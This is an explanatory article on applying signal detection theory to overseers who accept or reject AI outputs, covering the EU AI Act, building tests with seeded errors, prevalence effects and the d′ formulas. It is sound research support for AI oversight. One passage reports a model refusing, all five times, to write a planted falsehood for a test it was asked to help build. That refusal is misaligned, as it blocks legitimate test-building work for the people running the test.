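# Measuring and training overseers' judgement of AI errors with signal detection theory

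## What an overseer judges, and why accuracy alone misleads

Signal detection theory is a way to measure how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart when the evidence is noisy, such as a faint tone from silence or a tumour from healthy tissue. In the last few years, researchers have begun to apply it to overseers of AI systems. An overseer decides whether to accept or reject an AI system's output. Overseers are usually people, though some experiments use a second AI system instead.

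A programmer reviewing code written by an AI system reads each proposed change and either merges it or sends it back. A few of the changes contain a bug that will cause trouble later, but when deciding, the programmer cannot be certain which ones do. A radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a head scan makes the same kind of decision.

European law will make this job compulsory in many settings. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general AI law, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates borrowers as high-risk. Under the Commission's *Article 14* text, as amended to 27 July 2026, overseers must be able to detect anomalies, override the system and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

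The duty does not apply yet. It was due on 2 August 2026 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same date for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By that October, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management. The rest were still in preparation, so auditors have no official test for the word "effectively".

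The EU's data protection supervisor warned that adding a human to an automated decision does not inherently lead to better outcomes (EDPS, 2025). Someone therefore has to check whether the human catches errors.

### Four outcomes and two quantities

Every review ends in one of four ways.

| | Overseer rejects | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is flawed** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is sound** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

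Textbooks call the bottom-right cell a "correct rejection" because the observer correctly rejects the idea that a signal is there. In this case an overseer accepts the output, so "correct acceptance" is a less confusing name.

False alarms are errors, though they are easy to forgive because a reviewer who sends back good code has at least been careful. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for job tests in which candidates may use AI, counts a false alarm when a candidate changes a true statement, or refuses or cancels something that breaks no written rule. A candidate who has doubts about something the rules allow should raise them with the person whose decision it is.

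Accuracy, the share of verdicts in the table that are right, mixes two quantities, sensitivity and response bias. Suppose the reviewer forms an impression of how wrong each change looks. Buggy changes look worse on average, but the impressions overlap, because some bugs look clean and some good code looks odd. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions that flawed and sound work make, in standard deviations. *Response bias*, also called the criterion and written c, is how bad a change has to look before the reviewer sends it back. The reviewer is readier to reject when c is negative and readier to accept when it is positive.

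Wixted (2026) stresses in the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* that observers report what they actually perceived, and that noise sometimes makes one thing look like the other. In this picture, most errors are not guesses. The reviewer who merged the bug may have read every line and thought the code looked fine.

Wixted's example concerns memory for faces, but the same numbers can describe code review. Half of the changes submitted for review are flawed. An even-handed reviewer rejects 84% of the flawed changes and 16% of the sound ones, for an accuracy of 84%. A suspicious reviewer rejects 98% of the flawed changes and 50% of the sound ones, for an accuracy of 74%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, so they distinguish flawed from sound code equally well despite the difference in accuracy. They differ only in how readily they reject a change (c is 0 for the even-handed reviewer and −1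 for the suspicious one). A manager who went by accuracy would send the suspicious reviewer for training in finding bugs, which wouldn't address that difference. If a missed bug could bring down a hospital's records, the suspicious reviewer may even be the better person for the job.

Accuracy becomes a worse guide as flaws get rarer. Let the same two people review 1,000 changes of which 50 are flawed, and add a colleague who merges everything unread:

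| Reviewer | Flawed changes missed (of 50) | Sound changes rejected (of 950) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 8 | 152 | 84% |
| Suspicious | 1 | 475 | 52% |
| Merges everything | 50 | 0 | 95% |

When most of the work is correct, an overseer who catches no errors can get the highest accuracy score. Testing people only on flawed work creates the opposite problem, because anyone who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Wixted calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake.

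Researchers often measure agreement with the AI as well as accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) objects that neither measure shows whether a system's design has changed how much evidence its users want before they decide. Agreement falls when an overseer catches more errors, but also when they reject more good work.

This matters because the remedies differ. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. If those clinicians could not see the AI's mistakes, they need practice at seeing them, or better images, but if they noticed something odd and let it pass, they need a reason to overrule the AI sooner. The percentage doesn't show which happened. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, likewise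 argues that when accuracy rises, a single score cannot show whether the judge sees the difference better or has merely become more suspicious.

Wixted traces signal detection theory to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the felt heaviness of a weight varies at random from one lift to the next, so that the pattern of a person's mistakes shows how far apart two weights feel. The modern version took shape in the early 1950s, when statisticians and psychologists worked out how to measure detection from yes-or-no answers. David Green and John Swets wrote the classic account in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. The textbook chapter *Chapter 8 Signal Detection Theory* gives hearing tests and radar as literal cases of signals and noise, but the mathematics does not require a tone or a screen. Diagnostic medicine adopted the method in the 1970s and 1980s.

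### Confidence in the verdict

A reviewer can also say how sure they are of a verdict, as in "I'm sending this back, but I'm only 60% sure." People can be good at judging code but poor at judging how reliable their own verdicts are, or the reverse. If overseers know which of their verdicts are less reliable, an organisation can send only those to a second reader.

An overseer's confidence can be good in two ways, and it can be good in one without the other. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well confidence separates a person's own right verdicts from their wrong ones.

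An overseer who says "80%" after every verdict and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But these confidence ratings are useless for deciding what to check again, since the wrong verdicts get the same rating as the right ones. If 20 out of 100 verdicts are wrong, a second reader with time to check 20 would have to pick at random and would find about four of the errors.

Another overseer might also be right 80% of the time, but say "99%" after every right verdict and "90%" after every wrong one. These numbers are terrible as probabilities, because every verdict given at 90% is wrong. But the second reader can find all twenty mistakes by checking just the twenty verdicts marked 90%. This overseer has a *metacognitive bias*, a tendency to report high (or low) confidence regardless of accuracy. Such a bias is fairly easy to correct for once it has been measured. Nobody can correct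 the flat 80% in the same way, because it is the same for right and wrong verdicts.

In signal detection theory, as Wixted describes it, a confidence rating reflects the strength of the underlying signal. A change that looks far worse than the reviewer's line gets a confident rejection, and a change near the line gets a hesitant verdict. The theory therefore predicts that confident verdicts will usually be right. Researchers can measure how much of the evidence behind a verdict reaches the confidence rating with meta-d′, a second-order counterpart of d′.

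### Error detection as the core of oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed putting detection at the centre of research on oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Laws and ethical guidelines call for oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using AI. People can hardly reduce a risk they haven't noticed, so effective oversight depends on reliable error detection. Researchers should therefore study how the task, the system and the person affect overseers' sensitivity and response bias.

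Langer and colleagues use "error" to cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Signal detection theory applies fairly easily to inaccuracy, because there is a fact of the matter, such as whether a scan shows a haemorrhage. For unfairness, they point out, someone must first choose a standard for what counts as unfair.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) reuse their hiring example in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The provider of a system that shortlists job candidates requires the selection rate for any minority group to be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The rates are 0.30 and 0.40, a ratio of 75%, so the shortlist is unfair under the provider's rule. An overseer at the hiring company might find nothing wrong with the same shortlist, since picking one more woman would have made the rates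 equal.

In the two-by-two table, that overseer's acceptance is a miss by the provider's rule and a correct acceptance by the company's own judgement. Until someone settles which standard holds, nobody can compute a hit rate or, therefore, sensitivity. The law does not settle this in advance either. Laux and Ruschemeier note that EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition, and that an overseer protecting candidates' fundamental rights would have to follow that law over the provider's number. For court decisions, they hold that only another legal procedure can establish whether a legal procedure reached the right result.

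The method is still useful despite this limit. A tester can choose a rule, such as the 80% rule, explain it to the overseers and measure their sensitivity to violations of it. That measurement doesn't show whether the rule is a good one.

The same difficulty arises when regulators want proof of compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, observe that definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. They compare two approaches to testing compliance. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has heard about automation bias and that a stop button exists. This takes few resources, but an overseer who catches no errors can still pass. In the second, trained researchers watch overseers at work and record whether they detect bad outputs and correctly override them. Only this approach produces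 data for the table of four outcomes, but it may have to be repeated for each setting. They suggest combining the two, with empirical tests where a checklist leaves compliance unclear.

### Where detection sits in the work of oversight

Catching errors is only part of an overseer's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for the whole job that came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It describes oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes, and the intervention changes what there is to monitor next. In the paper's medical example, an AI tool flags suspected bleeding in head scans. A radiologist notices that a flag is wrong, judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override the flag and changes the report.

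Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring half as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. Monitoring can fail in three ways: the relevant information may never reach the overseer or may arrive too late, the overseer may not notice it, or the overseer may misjudge what it means. The framework includes the perceived downsides of errors and of interventions in the third. In signal detection terms, hidden or unnoticed cues should lower sensitivity, while perceived downsides seem more likely to affect how much evidence the overseer requires before intervening.

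A person who sees one case at a time cannot detect some errors, such as a skewed selection rate, which shows up only across many candidates. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or others watch for patterns over days or weeks. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* similarly suggests that physicians may find malfunctions hard to detect, and that hospitals and developers with monitoring tools may be better placed to find them at scale.

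After detecting an error, the overseer still has to intervene, which requires the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) had already listed similar conditions: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. Detecting an error is part of the knowledge condition. A reviewer with an excellent d′ whose objections the release manager routinely ignores lacks the power to change what happens, and no test of judgement would reveal this.

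## Building a test from AI outputs whose errors are known

To fill in the table of four outcomes, a tester needs a set of AI outputs and must know which are flawed. Assembling the set takes most of the work, and some seemingly minor choices, such as how many of the outputs are flawed, can greatly change the results.

### What counts as an error

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats a defect as anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or a fabricated citation. This works if the owner has settled views, but otherwise graders will disagree about the same output. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two AI models graded how much various details in clinical notes mattered, and their grades matched barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa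 was 0.66 with a written rubric, although that comparison also used a different pair of models and different items.

Test designers must also define when an omission is an error. A consultation contains more than a doctor needs to write down, so a short note can be adequate. Fox and colleagues count a note as flawed if it omits a core fact from the consultation, and they acknowledge this is stricter than clinical practice. Under their rule, a doctor's sensible decision to accept a short note can count as a miss.

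### Natural errors and seeded errors

Natural errors are mistakes the AI system made by itself. The main argument for using them is that overseers will face them at work. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* used natural errors. The AI disagreed with the reference standard in 12% of cases, and readers accepted 70% of its false negatives and about three quarters of its false positives. At a 12% error rate, a tester who wants 50 flawed cases has to collect more than 400.

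Testers are also limited to the natural errors that somebody has found. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%). They couldn't tell from this how many mistakes the checker had missed, because nobody had a complete list. To estimate that, they planted 90 mistakes, and the checker found 60% of them.

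*Seeded errors* are mistakes that the tester plants in a sound output. The tester therefore knows the right answer and controls the number and severity of the errors. Asking an AI system to make the errors doesn't always work. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the proposal for job tests mentioned earlier, the designers told a model to state a falsehood about the test materials. It refused all five times, and sometimes its explanation revealed the planned error. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied.

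Seeded errors may be easier to find than natural ones, or differ from them in other ways. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* based its 127 seeded errors on commonly reported patterns, but cautions that such errors can't capture the full variety of clinical mistakes. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants' ratings of an AI depended heavily on whether its misses were plausible. They were rating the AI rather than trying to catch its errors, but the result is a reason to avoid a test made up of absurd mistakes. A tester can include some natural errors and compare hit rates for the two kinds. This check is imperfect because the natural errors available are the ones an earlier reviewer caught.

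Some designs put several errors in one item. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) put four into each copy of a scientific paper, and AI reviewers caught an error about equally often whether the most obvious of the other three was subtle (47%), clear (50%) or blatant (45%). Every copy had four errors, so the experiment didn't test whether reviewers catch an error more or less often when it is the only one. One error per item is simpler if the overseer gives one verdict per item.

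Omissions are the hardest errors to seed. They are also common, making up 54% to 86% of all errors in three audits of AI-written clinical notes that Fox and colleagues cite. Deleting a sentence is often not enough, because real notes repeat facts. About a third of the facts that Fox and colleagues mapped appeared in more than one place. Of their 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, only 71 passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

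A test that seeds only false statements and no omissions may overstate the overseer's ability, particularly if the overseer is an AI system. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of notes, one flawed and one clean. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, and guessing would give 50%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People may not share this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

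### Sound items that look wrong

Litvak did not count false positives, so the test could not penalise a system for objecting to everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends preventing this by scoring false alarms as well as hits and putting true but surprising statements beside the errors. To pass, a candidate must catch the errors without flagging correct content.

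In a financial brief, a surprising but true item might be the claim that revenue tripled because the company bought a rival. Overseers will accept it if they check the filing, but not if they reject whatever looks odd. If every sound item were this surprising, the test would produce more false alarms than ordinary work does, so most sound items should be ordinary.

Fox and colleagues also kept an error-free but otherwise identical copy of every flawed note, so overseers can't pick out the flawed notes by their length or style. If each overseer sees only one note from each pair, they can't find the error by comparing the two.

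### Where the right answers come from

Expert labels can be wrong. Researchers often grade AI-written clinical notes against reference notes written by clinicians. Fox and colleagues audited 98 of these reference notes, and every one had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript of its consultation. The notes came from two collections, which averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note. The team built its answer key from the transcripts instead. It also repaired the notes, but 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest check.

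Seeding doesn't remove this problem, because the original document may already contain errors. *To Err Is Human* found more than four confirmed mistakes per paper. If someone seeds such a paper and an overseer objects to one of the original mistakes, the objection will count as a false alarm under the key.

Panels of experts can also miss errors. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covered 3,902 head scans, each read for bleeding by two radiologists and three AI tools. All five found no bleeding in 3,517 scans, and only the remaining 385 went to adjudication. If all five missed a bleed, the answer key would therefore list that scan as clean. This could have happened, since both radiologists missed eight bleeds that at least one of the tools detected.

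AI outputs may have no label when the work is beyond the experts' ability. If no panel can tell whether an AI system's research plan is sound, nobody can score an overseer's decision to accept it. There are a few partial solutions.

One way to test overseers on known errors is to use tasks where a mechanical check can show whether an answer is right. Lijo used briefs made of figures from company filings, so every figure was either right or wrong. But many of the decisions that most need an overseer have no such check, and skill at checking figures may not carry over to them.

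A tester can also wait for outcomes, such as whether a patient turns out to have cancer. This is slow, and a sound plan can still fail through bad luck. Outcomes are missing for much of what overseers reject, since nobody learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. Recorded outcomes can lack detail. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the outcomes showed which women had cancer but not where it was in the image. The researchers used the location marked by a majority of readers and dropped six cases in which fewer than 60% of the ratings agreed. They note that the majority may still have marked something that wasn't the cancer.

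Finally, a tester can use a panel with more time and better sources than the overseer gets. This helps when overseers make mistakes because they are rushed, but not when the whole profession shares a false belief.

### The prevalence effect

*Prevalence* is the share of outputs that are flawed. Testers like to set it near half so that they collect data on hits and false alarms at the same rate. In real work, prevalence is often much lower. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, for example, gives a figure of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. When targets are this rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

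Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the low prevalence effect in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses in that study rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Professionals show the effect too. According to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They're Rare* (2011), radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a set where half the cases were positive, but 30% of the same cancers in the clinic. Wolfe urged some caution about how the cases were selected.

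How well people detect targets depends on how often each kind appears, as well as on the overall rate. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer of AI-written code might therefore catch most common bugs but miss a kind that appears once a year.

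*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see whether sensitivity (d′) or response bias (c) was responsible for the low-prevalence effect. In the low-prevalence conditions, c shifted strongly towards "nothing there" (a standardised difference of 1.80), which for an overseer means accepting the output. d′ did not change reliably (0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in c, so publication bias may have inflated the average shift.

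The even-handed reviewer described earlier missed 16% of the flawed changes when half of all changes were flawed. If flaws become rare and the reviewer's c rises from 0 to 1 while d′ stays at 2.0, the reviewer misses 50% of the flawed changes and rejects only 2% of the sound ones. Some of this shift is sensible, because the best threshold depends on prevalence. But it means that a test with half its items flawed measures d′ at best, and does not predict the miss rate in a job where 1% of items are flawed.

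The effect could be weaker or stronger for overseers than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in c when people learned after every item whether they had been right, and they cite several experiments in which the effect disappeared without such feedback. Overseers seldom get this feedback, so the problem may be smaller for them than in laboratory studies.

However, d′ probably wouldn't stay constant in document review as it does in visual search, because reviewers can skip parts of a long document. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-drafted briefs with nine figures each. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. An overseer has no evidence about a figure they haven't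 checked, so skipped checks should reduce d′ itself. Lijo tested only one AI model, so the result isn't direct evidence about people, but people's attention lapses too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. They did this badly even though flaws were fairly common, at 22% of the drafts, and the result doesn't show how they would do if only 1% were flawed.

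Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of them, and the majority vote of seven people did even worse, because voting amplifies an error that most of the voters make.

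### Verdicts and confidence ratings

The simplest response an overseer can give is to accept or reject the output. It helps to also ask where the error is, because an overseer who rejects a flawed report over a correct sentence hasn't found the flaw. An omission has no location, so the overseer has to write down what is missing.

To measure confidence, a tester can ask for a rating after each verdict, for example from 50% (guessing) to 100% (certain). Alternatively, a single slider can record the probability that the output is flawed, as in Epping and colleagues' field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. When flaws were rare, the slider did little to reduce individual miss rates, but averaging nine slider ratings led to fewer missed cancerous cells than combining nine yes-or-no votes.

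Asking for both a verdict and a rating is safer than using a slider alone, which doesn't show what the overseer would do. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of a dangerous bug may reasonably send the code back, and a tester who counts everything under 50% as an acceptance would record that decision wrongly. Percentages are better than labels such as "fairly sure" for measuring calibration, though any measure based on confidence will need many more items than d′ does.

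### Conditions during the test

Some overseers, such as radiologists reading a scan, can form a view before they see the AI's. A programmer reviewing an AI's code change can't, because there is nothing to review until the AI has written it. When a reader agrees with a wrong AI, the AI may have misled them, or they may have made the same mistake independently, and a recorded first view shows which. In the fetal ultrasound study, AI assistance raised agreement between readers from 26% to 72% and made them considerably more accurate overall, so some of the AI's influence was plainly good. However, recording a first view takes time and changes the task of checking. If overseers will see the AI's answer first at work, they should also see it first in the main test, and first views should be collected from a separate group.

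The tester also has to decide whether overseers may use AI themselves. The SIAA Standard, a work-sample test described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, lets them. The score may then measure the assistant instead of the overseer. When the designers gave their model a draft with planted errors and the source document, it corrected all of the errors in every run. They define an item's *AI floor* as the success rate of the best effortless strategy, such as pasting in the task and submitting the reply. If the floor is 50%, a test needs three times as many items for the same precision. The designers screen each item by running the model on it alone, but so far their evidence comes from simulated candidates, and they work for the institute that is developing the test commercially.

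Overseers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual and will expect errors. Hiding seeded errors in live work avoids this, but it can change the behaviour being tested. On the labelling platform, a third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells among these images from 20% to 50%. People then missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms on the other images, where the share stayed at 20%. An employer might welcome that shift, but a test like this would underestimate the miss rate in a workplace without planted items.

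Hidden tests also take up working time, and a planted error that the overseer misses must never reach a patient or customer. *Can radiologists learn from airport baggage screening* surveyed academic radiologists about mixing fictional patients into their clinical work. Of those who answered, 44% thought it a bad idea and 31% a good one. The most common worry was lost clinical time.

### The cost of proving that oversight works

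If an overseer catches all ten errors in a test, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that their true miss rate is below 26%. This follows from the standard binomial calculation, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses for its AI runs. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the overseer would have to catch 59 errors out of 59. At a realistic prevalence of 1%, a test with 59 flawed outputs would also include about 5,800 sound ones. One overseer would need nearly 500 hours to review them all at five minutes each.

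In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues point out that an organisation may have to repeat empirical tests whenever the AI system or the staff change, which makes checklists attractive to anyone who has to comply with the AI Act. They worry particularly about small businesses, which may have no compliance department. But they warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend its oversight in hindsight as the best possible. A balanced test of a few hundred items is a reasonable compromise. It can show whether overseers can tell flawed work from sound work, but not how many flaws they will let through in everyday work.

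## Calculating detection ability and response bias, and choosing a threshold

The test yields a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each overseer. Two formulas convert these rates into sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). The formulas come from a simple model of how an overseer decides, and they can give misleading results when the model doesn't fit.

### Two overlapping curves

Let x be how wrong an output looks to the overseer. Across sound outputs, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. These two values are arbitrary because impressions have no natural scale. Across flawed outputs, x follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a mean of d′. The overseer rejects an output when x is above a threshold k.

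The hit rate H is then the share of the flawed curve above k, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the sound curve above k. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z for the reverse function, which turns a share back into a position. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel, z is NORM.S.INV. The model gives:

H = Φ(d′ − k) and F = Φ(−k)

Applying z to both gives z(H) = d′ − k and z(F) = −k. Subtracting the second from the first removes the threshold:

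d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias is the distance from the threshold to the point halfway between the two curves, so c = k − d′/2. Substituting for k and d′:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Signal detection theory also applies when the evidence is clear but ambiguous, rather than faint or blurred. O'Brien and Feldman's *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks* gives the example of guessing someone's sex from their height. "5 feet 6 inches" is easy to read, but it fits many men and many women. When people did this task in experiments, their d′ matched the overlap between the two sets of heights.

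Studies define hits differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Counting rejection of wrong advice as a hit and rejection of correct advice as a false alarm would give the same d′ but reverse the sign of c. The paper also includes only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so its d′ covers a narrower set of decisions than one calculated from a review of all outputs.

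### Two overseers with the same accuracy

Two overseers each review 100 outputs, of which 20 are flawed. Overseer A catches 10 flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 4 sound ones. Overseer B catches 16 and wrongly rejects 10. Each overseer judges 86 outputs correctly.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 10/20 = 0.50 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate F | 4/80 = 0.05 | 10/80 = 0.125 |
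| d′ | 1.64 | 1.99 |
| c | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| d′ with log-linear correction | 1.59 | 1.92 |
| 95% confidence interval for corrected d′ | 0.90 to 2.29 | 1.23 to 2.61 |
| c with log-linear correction | 0.80 | 0.17 |

For A, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ is 1.645 and c is about 0.82. B seems to detect flaws better than A and to be more willing to reject.

The formulas fail for anyone who catches every flaw or raises no false alarms, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The *log-linear correction* avoids this by adding 0.5 to each of the hit and false-alarm counts, and 1 to each of the counts of flawed and sound outputs. A's hit rate becomes 10.5/21 and the false-alarm rate becomes 4.5/81.

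A common alternative, which Wixted gives, changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/N and 1 with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of items. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two rules on simulated tests where the true d′ was known. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d′ on average, while the alternative could err in either direction. For a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, estimates averaged 2.98 with the log-linear rule and 3.12 with the alternative. It makes sense to apply the log-linear rule to every overseer, since correcting only some overseers' rates would make the scores harder to compare.

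Neither rule can make up for a test that was too easy. An overseer who makes no mistakes gets a corrected d′ of 4.48 on a test with 20 flawed and 80 sound outputs, but 3.38 on one with 10 of each, solely because the first test is longer.

The confidence intervals in the table use a standard approximation for the variance of d′:

H(1 − H)/[N₁φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F)/[N₂φ(z(F))²]

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of flawed and sound outputs, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. The table uses the corrected rates and totals. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Hautus's simulations suggest that such intervals are rough, because estimates of d′ are not normally distributed when tests are short or thresholds are extreme.

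If the two sets of verdicts are independent, the difference in corrected d′ is 0.33, with an interval from −0.66 to 1.31, so the test can't show that B is better at detecting flaws. It can only just show that B is more inclined to reject outputs. The difference in c is 0.63, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.12, which is narrower because the standard error of c is half that of d′. An employer who replaced A with B on this evidence might get only a different threshold. Confirming a gap in d′ of this size would take about 900 outputs, 180 of them flawed, which is about nine times as many as in this test.

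Pooling several overseers' verdicts gives a larger sample, but Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn against it unless the overseers have similar sensitivity and bias. The even-handed and suspicious reviewers described at the start each had a d′ of 2.0, but their pooled verdicts give a d′ of 1.78.

### The ROC curve

When an overseer's threshold moves, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate rise or fall together. The *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC, is a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Someone who rejects nothing is at the bottom left corner, and someone who rejects everything is at the top right. Guessing produces the straight diagonal between them, and better detection bends the curve towards the top left, where the hit rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low.

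A single set of accept-or-reject verdicts gives only one point on this curve. Graded ratings give several. Suppose B had rated each output from 1 (surely sound) to 4 (surely flawed). A tester can first count only the 4s as rejections, then the 3s and 4s, then everything except the 1s:

| Ratings counted as rejections | Flawed outputs (of 20) | Sound outputs (of 80) | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
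| 4 | 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 19 | 34 | 0.95 | 0.425 |

Each row shows the same overseer's results at a stricter or more lenient threshold. A scale with r ratings gives r − 1 points.

The area under the curve summarises detection without reference to any one threshold. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. It is also the probability that the overseer would pick out the flawed output if shown one flawed and one sound output together. Joining B's points with straight lines gives an area of 0.89. This is usually too low, because the true curve bulges above the lines. The usual remedy is to convert each rate to its z value, fit a straight line that predicts z(H) from z(F), and compute:

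area = Φ(intercept/√(1 + slope²))

For B the intercept is about 1.85 and the slope about 0.93, so the area is 0.91.

Testers can also measure this directly by showing outputs in pairs and asking which is flawed, as in the paired clinical notes described earlier. Wixted recommends such forced choices for a simple measure of performance, because there is no threshold to worry about and percent correct works well. But an overseer at work usually sees one output at a time, and a forced choice doesn't measure how readily they would reject it.

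### When the curves have different widths

Everything so far except the fitted area assumes that impressions of flawed and sound outputs vary by the same amount. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, calls this a restrictive assumption that the data do not support. It is doubtful for AI outputs too, because some flaws are glaring and others nearly invisible, which should spread out the curve for flawed outputs.

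Suppose the flawed curve is 1.5 times as wide as the sound one, and its mean is 2 units higher. An overseer who rejects only when x is above 2 will have a measured d′ of 2.0. If the same overseer lowers the threshold to 0.5, measured d′ falls to 1.5. The overseer appears to have become worse at detecting flaws, although only the threshold has changed.

A tester needs ratings to notice this problem. The slope of the fitted line estimates the width of the sound curve divided by the width of the flawed one, so a slope well below 1 means that flawed outputs vary more. B's slope of 0.93 gives little cause for concern, although 20 flawed outputs can't settle the question. When the slope is far from 1, testers can report the area or an adjusted index:

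dₐ = √2 × intercept/√(1 + slope²)

In the example with the wider flawed curve, dₐ is 1.57 at both thresholds.

Some researchers try to avoid the bell curves altogether by using "nonparametric" indices. The most popular is A′, which estimates the area under the ROC from a single pair of rates. When H is at least as large as F:

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F)/[4H(1 − F)]

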